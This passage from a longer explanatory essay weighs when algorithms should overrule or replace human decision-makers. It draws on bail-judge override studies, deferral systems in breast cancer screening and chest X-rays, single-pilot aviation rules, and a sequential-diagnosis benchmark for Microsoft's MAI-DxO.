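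Regulators have found it hard to sort pilots reliably. Some Cessna Citation jet models require two pilots, but for 40 years the FAA granted exemptions that let specially trained pilots fly them alone. It ended the exemptions in September 2026 after a review found "widespread noncompliance" with their conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The decision affects about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

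According to a summary accompanying Godlewski's article, the FAA denied or withdrew the exemptions of 13 of the 14 training providers, and the problems it found included improper training and falsified records. The summary also reports that the accident rate with one pilot was twice the rate with two, though differences in the flights and pilots may explain part of that gap. The falsified records are a serious problem regardless, because a rule that gives safe people more control depends on somebody certifying honestly who is safe, and a business that sells the training has a reason to pass its customers.

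### Flying with fewer pilots

Airliners raise the opposite question of whether automation is now good enough to remove a pilot. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. European rules currently require two pilots for commercial flights in any jet, or in other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Because the rule depends on the aircraft, even an outstanding pilot can't qualify to fly an airliner alone.

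The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has concluded that the proposal can't be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots in today's cockpits. Its conclusion draws on the project by Rutten and colleagues, which used interviews, a survey and simulator experiments to study periods of up to 150 minutes with one pilot resting.

One of the main problems was detecting when a pilot can no longer fly. A simulation study suggested that a colleague takes 90 seconds on average to notice. Software could look for odd control inputs, but a healthy pilot may do nothing for a long time during a quiet cruise, which makes them hard to distinguish from an unconscious one. There was also no adequate substitute for a second pilot checking the first one's work.

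Waking the other pilot doesn't solve the problem immediately. Earlier research suggests that people can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. The simulator experiments didn't detect this effect on performance, but they had few participants. When an emergency cut the rest period short, crews reported difficulty working as a team again, partly because the resting pilot had been out of touch with the flight for so long. Toilet breaks are also an obstacle, because healthy pilots go about every two hours on average and the planned period alone is longer than that.

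These findings don't prove that flying with one pilot would be more dangerous. Rutten and colleagues couldn't judge how well some planned systems would work because manufacturers hadn't given them the details. EASA now plans to develop and test new cockpit technology on flights with two pilots before it considers removing one. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was also moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation in September.

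Testing with two pilots is sensible because a human can still catch the machine's mistakes. It can show, for instance, whether a camera detects drowsiness as quickly as a colleague does. But it can't fully show how a pilot would cope alone for two hours, so regulators would still need simulator trials of solo flying before removing the second pilot.

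## Which judges should an algorithm overrule?

If only accuracy matters, an algorithm should overrule most bail judges. In the main study, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they went against its advice, and about 10% did better. The better judges had backgrounds similar to the others', so a court could identify them only by measuring their results. A second study suggests that even error-prone judges should still decide some of their cases.

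### Why bail is a good test

In aviation, individual pilots are rarely compared with the machine that might replace them, but bail courts make it possible to compare individual judges with an algorithm. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. In many courts, the judge first sees an algorithm's estimate of the risk of *misconduct*, which usually means missing a court date or getting arrested again. The algorithm may also recommend release or jail, and a judge who decides otherwise makes an *override*.

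Judges in the courts described here take whatever cases come up during their shifts, so two judges who work the same shifts see similar defendants. Differences in their results therefore mostly reflect the judges. Bail also has a narrow legal aim, to release most people while keeping misconduct low, and courts record whether released defendants commit misconduct.

Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. If a judge jails someone harmless, no record shows the mistake. To compare a judge with an algorithm that would have released some of the people the judge jailed, researchers need to estimate how those people would have behaved.

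Near-random assignment of judges helps fill this gap. In an invented example, a strict judge and a lenient one each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them miss court. Even if the 10 jailed defendants would all have missed court, the total would be 28. The strict judge releases 60, and 12 of them miss court. Because the two groups are similar, at most 28 − 12 = 16 of the 40 people that judge jailed, or 40%, would have missed court.

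### How judges compared with the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges, and recommends jail for the riskiest 16% of defendants. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended jailing and jailed 12% of those it recommended releasing.

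A judge might override the algorithm only because they are stricter or more lenient than its designers. To separate strictness from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of a judge's overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Both rates count only released defendants. For example, if a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, the algorithm's group is the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If 16% of the judge's group commit misconduct and 13% of the algorithm's group would have, the overrides added 3 percentage points to the misconduct rate. Judges can't improve their results simply by jailing more people, because the algorithm would then jail equally many.

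The algorithm's misconduct rate has to include some people whom judges jailed. Angelova and colleagues estimated it from how misconduct among low-scoring defendants varied with the share each judge released, extending the trend to a judge who would release them all. The trend didn't have to extend far because many judges already released nearly all low-scoring defendants.

On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 3.4 points. The results were similar when the study counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When it weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. So the apparently weaker judges were probably not just concentrating on preventing the most serious crimes.

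Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. This figure is much less certain, with a 95% interval from about 42% to 97%. It depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released. Among the defendants judges did release, 15.9% committed misconduct. Releasing everyone would thus lower the misconduct rate among released defendants but raise the number who commit misconduct from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would be free.

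### Can a court tell which judges to trust?

The better judges were similar to the others in experience, gender, race and political party, and they overrode the algorithm about as often. Only a background in law enforcement predicted performance. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. But the study tested about eight traits, so this one result could easily be due to chance and would be a poor reason to take decisions away from a former officer.

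In hiring, by contrast, frequent overrides are a warning sign. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li's finding that managers who overrode job applicants' test results more often ended up with worse hires. An employer could therefore start by limiting the managers who override most often, but a court that did the same would restrict good and bad judges about equally.

A judge's past results are a better guide. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and used the earlier half to predict how the judge would compare with the algorithm in the later one. A judge predicted to do 1 point worse than the algorithm did about 0.7 points worse. So the differences between judges partly reflect lasting skill.

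Even so, a single judge's record is usually too short to show whether the algorithm would do better. The average judge in the study released about 500 defendants. If their true misconduct rate is 16%, chance alone can easily move the measured rate by 3 points in either direction, which is more than the average gap between judges and the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to rely on. For a judge with 5,000 cases, the margin would be only about 1 point, but many judges will never hear that number.

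An algorithm could overrule every judge and still get most of the benefit of overruling only the weaker ones. Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges into a likely weaker group, whose misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's, and a likely stronger group, whose rate was 1.5 points below. The average across all judges was 2.4 points above the algorithm's rate, so the stronger group must have handled about a fifth of the cases. Overruling everyone would then lower misconduct by 2.4 points, while overruling only the weaker group would lower it by about 2.7. This small advantage may be partly luck, because the researchers used the same cases to sort the judges and to measure them.

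If accuracy were all that mattered, a sensible default would be to follow the algorithm unless a judge had a long record of beating it. The court could also send more cases to those judges, which would make fuller use of their skill than just exempting them from the algorithm.

### What good judges know that the algorithm doesn't

The usual argument for letting people override an algorithm is that they may have *private information*, meaning facts that are available to them but not to the algorithm. For example, a bail judge may know that a defendant is homeless or has a mental illness, neither of which is included in the city's risk score.

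The stronger and weaker judges used the information available to the algorithm in almost the same way. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from that information alone. Following the predictions would have led to nearly identical misconduct rates among the two groups' defendants. The stronger judges did better than their predicted decisions would have, and the weaker judges did worse. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from how they used information the algorithm didn't have.

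Weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no phone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They also gave too little weight to warnings from court staff, such as a note that the defendant might be a threat to someone. But these habits account for only about 1 point of the 3.5-point gap between the weaker judges and the algorithm. Most of the rest probably comes from the same judge treating similar defendants differently.

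News about other defendants was one source of inconsistency. Angelova and colleagues studied judges' decisions after they heard the case of someone accused of committing murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while stronger judges' rate barely changed. Misconduct among released defendants didn't detectably fall. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants.

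Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, and less on race. They also ordered drug or alcohol conditions and pretrial supervision more often, while weaker judges relied more on money bail. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, some of the stronger judges may be better at helping people than at predicting what they will do. An algorithm that chose only between release and jail would lose that benefit.

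If private information, such as a defendant's drug use or finances, helps to predict misconduct, a court could record it and add it to the algorithm's inputs. Stronger judges would then have less of an advantage, and the case for exempting them would be weaker. But some useful information may be hard to record, and asking every defendant about mental illness has drawbacks.

Evidence from medicine is mixed as well. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Abaluck and colleagues in which most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable medical justification. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. Since doctors have good reason to choose well for themselves and their families, some of those departures probably reflect expertise.

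### Replacing a judge on some defendants but not others

A court can trust a judge with some cases and not others. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) examined where New York City judges make errors and what would happen if an algorithm replaced them. It focused on the 25 busiest judges, each of whom heard at least 5,000 cases between 2008 and 2013.

Rambachan's test finds a judge mistaken only when no private information could justify the judge's decisions. In the earlier example, at most 40% of the defendants whom the strict judge jailed would have missed court. Suppose the same judge released another group with worse records, and 45% of them missed court. Whatever the judge knew about each person, jailing a few of the second group at random and releasing as many of the first at random would have reduced missed court dates on average.

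At least 20% of the judges (5 of 25) failed this test, even when Rambachan allowed each of them to treat defendants differently by race and age. Without a correction for the number of judges tested, another 7 failed. Using the same data, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) found in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that the share rose to at least 64% when misconduct included new arrests as well as missed court dates.

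The 20% figure is consistent with the 90% that Angelova and colleagues found because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues asked whether a judge did worse than an algorithm, while Rambachan asked whether any private information, or any preference of the kinds the test allows, could explain the judge's decisions. A judge can easily do worse than an algorithm while making decisions that such information or preferences could explain.

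The judges' largest errors all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. They treated the safest defendants as riskier than they were and the riskiest as safer than they were. Rambachan found no clear errors for defendants in the middle.

In a 2022 draft, Rambachan then compared three ways of using an algorithm, measuring welfare by the harm from missed court dates and from jailing people who would have shown up. Nobody knows whether jailed defendants would have shown up, so welfare has a range of possible values, and the comparison uses the lowest.

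| Judges replaced | Defendants affected | Change in worst-case welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Those with clear errors | All | Usually a gain, but a loss of up to 25% in some settings |
| Those with clear errors | Only the lowest- and highest-risk | Never a loss, and a gain of up to 20% in some settings |
| Those without clear errors | All | A loss in some settings |

The settings differ in how bad a needless detention is assumed to be relative to a missed court date. When it was assumed to be 0.3 to 0.8 times as bad, replacing the error-prone judges on every case brought no gain or made things worse. These judges may have had useful private information about medium-risk defendants, which was lost when the algorithm decided those cases. Replacing the judges only for defendants at very low or very high risk corrected their errors and kept that information.

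This policy combines user risk with case risk, since it depends on both the judge and the defendant. It resembles *deferral*, in which an algorithm decides some cases and passes the rest to a human, but here the split depends on the individual judge's errors.

The results are encouraging but less conclusive than "never a loss" suggests. A policy with a better worst case doesn't necessarily have better actual results. Rambachan appears to have used the same cases to find the errors and to evaluate the replacement, so a test on later cases would be stronger evidence. The method also assumes judges have no preferences about facts missing from the data. A judge who deliberately released more parents of young children, for instance, could appear to be making errors. New York has changed its bail rules since 2013, so its judges may now make different mistakes.

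Earlier work on New York considered replacing all the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce the number of people in jail by 42% without increasing crime (cited in Albright, 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*). But they pooled the judges' decisions, so their result can't show whose decisions to replace.

### Recommendations also shift blame

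Many courts give judges advice instead of overruling them. The advice can change decisions even when it contains no new information, because a judge who follows it may get less blame if something goes wrong.

Albright studied a Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011. Pretrial officers could already tell judges by phone whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The new law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

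The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose from 31% to about 46%, while the share among high-risk defendants hardly changed. Some judges may have ignored the risk levels until the law required them to pay attention, so part of this increase could reflect new information rather than the recommendation. To separate the two effects, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the high-risk cut-off, before and after the law. The recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by an estimated 30% to 40% in these borderline cases.

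Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people with a minor charge and no risk factors. Judges could already see that these defendants were low-risk, so the algorithm can hardly have given them new information.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone against advice takes all the blame for a later crime, while a judge who follows advice can share the blame with whoever wrote the recommendation. Albright infers this from the judges' decisions and doesn't measure blame directly. Judges may also have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Albright suggests that fear of blame could also explain why weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city became stricter after hearing about a violent crime. If so, a recommendation might steady them by protecting them from some of the blame.

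The same protection could discourage good overrides. A skilled judge who sees that a supposedly low-risk defendant is dangerous may still follow the recommendation because that is safer for the judge. If a court wants its best judges to use their private information, it should probably evaluate them on results over many cases, so that a single bad outcome matters less.

Kentucky's response may have been unusually strong. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on courts, concludes that algorithms have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them. If the judges who most need an accurate algorithm ignore it, it can't improve many decisions.

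### Do weaker performers do well with AI help?

There would be little reason to take decisions away from weak performers if AI help made them as good as strong ones. Two well-known field studies found opposite results.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents improved the most, by roughly a third, while the best agents gained little and the quality of their work fell slightly.

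Otis and colleagues ran an experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya, half of whom could ask an AI mentor for advice over WhatsApp. The average effect was close to zero, but owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The two groups received similar advice but differed in which suggestions they followed and how they carried them out.

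The difference between the tasks probably explains the contrast. A support agent could send a suggested reply almost unchanged, and because the software had learned from the company's best agents, its suggestions passed on some of their skill. A business owner had to decide which of several plausible ideas suited the business, and the people who most needed help were probably worse at making that choice.

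The weaker bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study mainly had trouble deciding when to depart from the algorithm's advice. In that respect they were closer to the Kenyan owners than to the support agents, although, like the agents, they were given a complete answer that they only had to accept. Since they already had this help, more advice of the same kind probably wouldn't fix the problem.

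Training might help weaker judges make better decisions. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which facts outside the algorithm are worth considering, and telling them what happened to the people they released. A court could try this before taking decisions away from any judge, though nobody has yet shown that it works. A court could also require a second judge to approve overrides by judges with poor records. Those judges could still use private information, but would find it harder to act on a hunch.

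### How far the bail results apply

The algorithms in these courts are simple by current standards. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk tools in use rely on older statistical methods, and they could identify only one court or parole system that used advanced machine learning. They cite a review of six pretrial tools with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. AUC is the measure of ranking accuracy used earlier for drivers.

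A better method makes little difference if it uses the same data. When Angelova and colleagues tried a more sophisticated algorithm with the same facts about each defendant, misconduct fell by only another 0.4 percentage points, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%. New kinds of data could matter more. A current AI model could read police reports and officers' notes, which contain some of the information that only the judge now has. The bail studies didn't test such a system, but fewer judges would probably do better than it.

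Bail is also unusual because it has one narrow goal. A judge who sentences a convicted person may consider punishment, deterrence and rehabilitation as well as the risk of another crime. If that judge departs from a risk score, he or she may be pursuing a different aim rather than making a mistake, and researchers can't distinguish the two with the methods used for bail. The same problem arises with a manager who hires for teamwork as well as speed. Even in bail, an arrest is an imperfect measure of crime, since it depends partly on where the police patrol.

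A court also owes the defendant more than an accurate decision, such as a chance to be heard and to challenge the decision. But leaving a judge in charge doesn't guarantee this either. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video from jail, and the judge typically asked no questions.

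## Should the machine take the easy cases or the hard ones?

A machine should take the cases on which it outperforms the doctor by the most, whether those are easy or hard. It usually gets the easy ones, such as scans that are almost certainly normal. Doctors seldom get these wrong, so the main benefit is more time for other patients. But in October 2026, Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system outperformed doctors by a wider margin on very hard cases than on ordinary ones.

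### Ranking cases by who gets them wrong

Hospitals that automate usually sort cases rather than doctors, often by case risk. A high-risk case isn't always hard. A scan with a large, obvious tumour is high-risk, but almost any radiologist will read it correctly. The hard scans tend to be the intermediate-risk ones, where the signs are ambiguous.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, proposed sorting cases by who is more likely to get them wrong:

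triage score = doctor's chance of error − machine's chance of error

The machine takes the cases with the highest scores, and doctors take the rest. This applies the earlier allocation rule to cases instead of people. Each automated case also frees some of a doctor's time, which can go towards a longer look or a second opinion on the remaining cases. The planner tries different cut-offs and keeps the one with the fewest errors overall.

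In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 scans of three kinds.

| Kind of scan | Number | Errors if doctors read them | Errors if the machine reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 7 | 7 |
| Subtle | 200 | 30 | 16 |
| Unusual | 100 | 10 | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 47 | 48 |

If the machine takes the clear and subtle scans and doctors take the unusual ones, the number of errors falls to 33. This benefit isn't visible in the totals, which make automation look pointless.

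Suppose the machine takes only the clear scans. This alone doesn't change the number of errors, because doctors and the machine each make 7 on those scans. But the doctors now have time to read each of the other 300 scans three times. If that prevents 40% of their errors on those scans, the total falls to 31. Giving the machine the subtle scans as well, with the same benefit from extra time on the unusual ones, would lower the total only to 29. So a hospital can get most of the benefit of automation without trusting the machine with the harder scans, provided that doctors spend the time they save on them.

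Raghu and colleagues tested their rule on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A neural network judged from photographs of the back of the eye whether a patient needed a specialist. The correct answer for each photograph was the grade that several doctors agreed on after discussing it. Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the network about 4%. The best split of the photographs between them had an error rate of about 3.5%, although doctors were more reliable than the network on only about 5% of the photographs.

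To apply the rule, Raghu and colleagues trained two more networks, one to predict where doctors would make mistakes and one to predict where the diagnostic network would. With these predictions they could pick out 44% of the images on which the diagnostic network made no errors. A hospital that considered a machine's error ten times as bad as a doctor's could still reasonably automate those images. The true error rate may not be zero, though, since even 500 images in a row without a mistake are compatible with a rate of 0.6%.

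The 3.5% figure comes from grades that doctors had already given, so it doesn't show how the split would work in a clinic. It is probably also a little too favourable, because Raghu and colleagues compared cut-offs on the same images they used to measure the results. But the split did much better when they ranked images by actual error rates instead of predicted ones, so improving the predictions of who will make a mistake may be more useful than improving the diagnosis itself.

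### Deferral algorithms

Raghu and colleagues' rule is an early example of deferral, which in its simplest form passes a case to a human whenever the algorithm isn't confident. The software company Vara (2026) describes a system for mammograms that clears the scans it confidently rates as normal and leaves the difficult ones to a radiologist. It also flags scans that look strongly like cancer, as a safety net.

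Deferral can help even when the machine is worse than the average doctor. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports a test on a large set of past mammograms. *Sensitivity* is the share of cancers a reader catches, and *specificity* is the share of healthy women the reader clears.

| Who reads the scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
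| Deferral | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The AI could have cleared 63% of the scans in one dataset. As with the New York bail judges, the best arrangement left the middle of the risk range to people.

The triage score must account for how likely the doctor is to be right, as well as the algorithm's confidence, because a case that is hard for the algorithm may be even harder for the doctor. Later algorithms therefore also learn from doctors' past decisions. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train the diagnostic model and the deferral rule together. The model can then focus on cases that doctors get wrong, even if it becomes less accurate on those it will pass to them anyway.

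Hospitals often buy AI that they can't retrain. CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published in 2023, adds a rule for when to defer to a doctor to an existing product. It needs only the product's scores, the doctors' decisions and the true diagnoses for a set of past patients. Calculated from past British mammograms, it would have reduced false alarms by 25% compared with two radiologists and an arbitrator, without missing more cancers, and cut the radiologists' work by two-thirds.

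Other versions take account of which doctor is available. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor et al., 2024) describes an algorithm that uses a few of a new doctor's past decisions to adjust which cases it passes to that doctor. This combines case risk with user risk, since a weak doctor would get fewer of the cases that the machine handles well. A few decisions should count for little at first, though, as with a driver's short record.

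All of these rules can fail when conditions change. If a hospital buys a new scanner, for example, the AI may be confidently wrong about images unlike the ones it learned from, and a rule based on confidence would pass none of those images to a doctor.

### One radiologist or two

The best evidence on sorting cases comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for nearly 106,000 women who joined in 2021 and 2022. The trial randomly assigned each woman to standard screening, in which two radiologists read her scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan for cancer risk and used the score to assign the scan to one radiologist or two. The software also helped radiologists spot suspicious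 areas.

Humans still read every scan. The trial therefore tested whether low-risk scans need less human attention, and says nothing directly about giving them none.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

About 90% of the scans in the AI group went to just one radiologist each, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That averages 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, or 45% fewer, close to the 44.3% reduction in workload the trial measured in its interim results.

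Cancers that appear between screenings, called *interval cancers*, are the most important outcome because they include the ones that screening missed. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly meets that goal.

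The improvement in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Together with the interval cancer rates, it implies that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced before the next screening. Finding them sooner may save some lives, but some women may be treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

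The trial also can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from the effect of highlighting suspicious areas. Sorting probably explains most of the saved work. Highlighting probably explains much of the extra detection, since reading a scan once instead of twice would not by itself find more cancer.

Results from ordinary screening programmes are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that when Denmark introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. These comparisons weren't randomised. For example, German radiologists chose when to use the software, so the scans they read with it may have differed from those they read without it.

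### Clearing scans without a radiologist

Some systems go further and clear the lowest-risk scans with no human reading. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reviews studies in which this removed between 20% and 70% of scans from radiologists' work. Many of those results came from simulations, but there is now a large prospective study.

Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a study that Elías-Cabot and colleagues in Spain published in March 2026. Radiologists read only about a third of the scans, and the AI cleared the rest. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% while detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. However, the number of women called back for more tests rose by 14.8%, more than the study's design allowed.

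Radiologists found more cancer while reading fewer scans, possibly because they knew the remaining scans were suspicious. If about 7 in 1,000 women have a detectable cancer and almost all of their scans are in the third that radiologists read, the rate among those scans is about 20 in 1,000. Radiologists who expect more cancer may look harder and call more women back. Detection and callbacks both rose with ordinary digital mammograms but stayed about the same with three-dimensional scans, where the workload still fell by 65.5%.

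These figures cover only cancers found at screening. To know whether letting the machine clear scans is safe, a programme also has to follow the women whose scans nobody read and count the cancers that appear later.

Chest X-rays are another candidate for automation. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review from January 2026, found that AI could handle an average of 42.3% of X-rays alone, and 54.8% in a study of more than half a million. The AI's average sensitivity was 97.8%, so it would miss about 2 of every 100 patients who had something wrong. The review gives a range of 53.6% to 95.5% for radiologists. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the radiologists' range depends heavily on their experience and on the disease, but they suggest that the right standard for the machine is well below perfection.

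The share of scans that AI can safely clear also depends on who the patients are. In the reviewed studies, the share ranged from 15% to 99.8%, largely because some samples contained many more sick people than others. So a hospital can't apply a screening programme's figure to its emergency department.

### Can a hospital pick out the doctors who need help?

In Yu and colleagues' study of radiologists, described earlier, experience, unaided accuracy, specialising in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools didn't reliably predict who would gain from AI. This weakens the case for sorting by doctor as well as by case. The quality of the AI's advice mattered more, because wrong predictions made the radiologists less accurate. A hospital would therefore do better to find out which cases the AI is reliable on than to try to choose which radiologists should have it.

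Identifying weak doctors would still help in deciding whom to replace, since replacing a doctor works regardless of how that doctor responds to advice. But doctors' records have the same problem as those of drivers and judges. At the rates in the Swedish trial, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year sees about 34 women with cancer. If the radiologist catches 74% of cancers in the long run, chance alone can easily move one year's figure by 15 percentage points in either direction. Even after five years the margin would be nearly 7 points, about the size of the difference between the two groups in the trial. Hospitals could learn more quickly by having every radiologist read the same test set, with many more cancers than usual, though people may try harder in a test.

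In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) showed some radiologists an AI's estimated probability of disease, some the patient's history, some both, and some neither. The history improved their accuracy. The AI's estimates didn't on average, because confident estimates improved accuracy while uncertain ones reduced it.

Radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight compared with their own opinions, and mistakenly treated them as independent evidence. If a radiologist and the AI both suspect pneumonia because of the same faint shadow, the radiologist may count that shadow twice and become more certain than it justifies. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either a human or the AI alone, and few to a human with AI advice.

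*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) later reported a similar result from a fact-checking experiment. Automating the decisions the AI was confident about was valuable, but showing people its predictions for the rest added almost nothing.

The Swedish trial, in which radiologists with AI help did well, seems to support the opposite conclusion. The form of the advice may explain the difference. A mark on a mammogram shows the radiologist a specific spot to check. When the AI gives only a probability, the radiologist has nothing to check and has to decide how much to trust it.

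### When the machine is better at the hard cases

Reading a scan is a narrow task. A doctor diagnosing a patient from the beginning also has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built a test of this from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short summary of the patient. A separate AI model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the doctor or system asks for it.

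Microsoft's MAI-DxO has a language model act as a panel of medical experts. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system asks about the patient's history and examination, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its list of likely diseases as it goes.

In an early version of the study, MAI-DxO scored 85.5%, while 21 experienced physicians averaged 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the physicians couldn't use textbooks or consult colleagues, as they would at work. The final study, published in *Science* in October 2026, addressed the part about textbooks. MAI-DxO got 83% of the cases right, physicians with textbooks and online references got 36%, and physicians without them got 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*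 (2026). References helped the physicians a lot but closed less than a quarter of the gap.

The other half of the objection still stands, because the study compared MAI-DxO with individual generalists, not teams of specialists. A patient with a baffling illness would normally end up seeing specialists, so the generalists' 36% overstates the user risk that the machine would replace in a large hospital. That figure may be about right for a rural clinic with no specialist nearby.

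On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%, a lead of 33 percentage points. Its lead on very hard cases was 47 points, because it did about equally well on both sets while the doctors did much worse on the hard one. Under the triage rule, a hospital that could use the system for only some patients would give it the hard cases first, which is the reverse of what screening programmes do.

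With the machine this far ahead, letting the doctor overrule its diagnosis could do a lot of harm. If their mistakes are unrelated, then in 100 very hard cases the doctor would be right and the machine wrong about 6 times, and the reverse would happen about 53 times. A doctor who always insisted on their own diagnosis would lose almost nine correct diagnoses for each one gained. The true balance may be even worse, because the doctor probably also gets wrong the cases that the machine gets wrong.

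A doctor could still use a veto well if they could tell which disagreements with the machine to act on. The bail studies suggest that a few people can do this, mainly because they have information the algorithm lacks. A doctor may notice that a patient is hiding how much they drink, or that a lab result belongs to someone else. As in bail courts, it may be better to give the machine these facts than to overrule it.

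Other kinds of human control don't require people to be better than the machine at diagnosis. The patient can refuse a test or choose between treatments. A doctor can require a confirming test before a risky operation, which guards against the machine's rare but serious mistakes without replacing its diagnosis. Hospitals can track the system's results over many patients and withdraw it if the results get worse.

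The 83% is a limited guide for hospitals because the simulated cases leave out most of the patients a clinic sees. Each published case has a known and usually remarkable diagnosis. Clinics mostly see people with minor complaints, many of whom recover before anyone finds the cause. A system that looks for rare diseases could order many needless tests for them. The evaluation did count the estimated cost of what the system ordered, and a cheaper version still scored 81%, but all the patients in it had something seriously wrong.

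The simulation also supplied accurate findings on request, whereas real patients forget things and contradict themselves, and someone has to feel the abdomen and judge whether it is tender. Some of the published cases may also have been in the AI's training data, although its similar score on the emergency cases suggests memory wasn't the main reason for its success.

Rao and colleagues found that language models were very accurate at the final diagnosis but weaker at the earlier step of listing the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms (HealthDay, *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis*, 2026). That list determines which tests the patient gets. MAI-DxO's panel is designed to manage this step, so the finding may not apply to it, but a hospital using an ordinary chatbot shouldn't expect MAI-DxO's results.

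Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. The study will test the system on real conversations, but to learn whether patients end up healthier, researchers would also have to let its diagnoses affect treatment.

### Do doctors lose skill?

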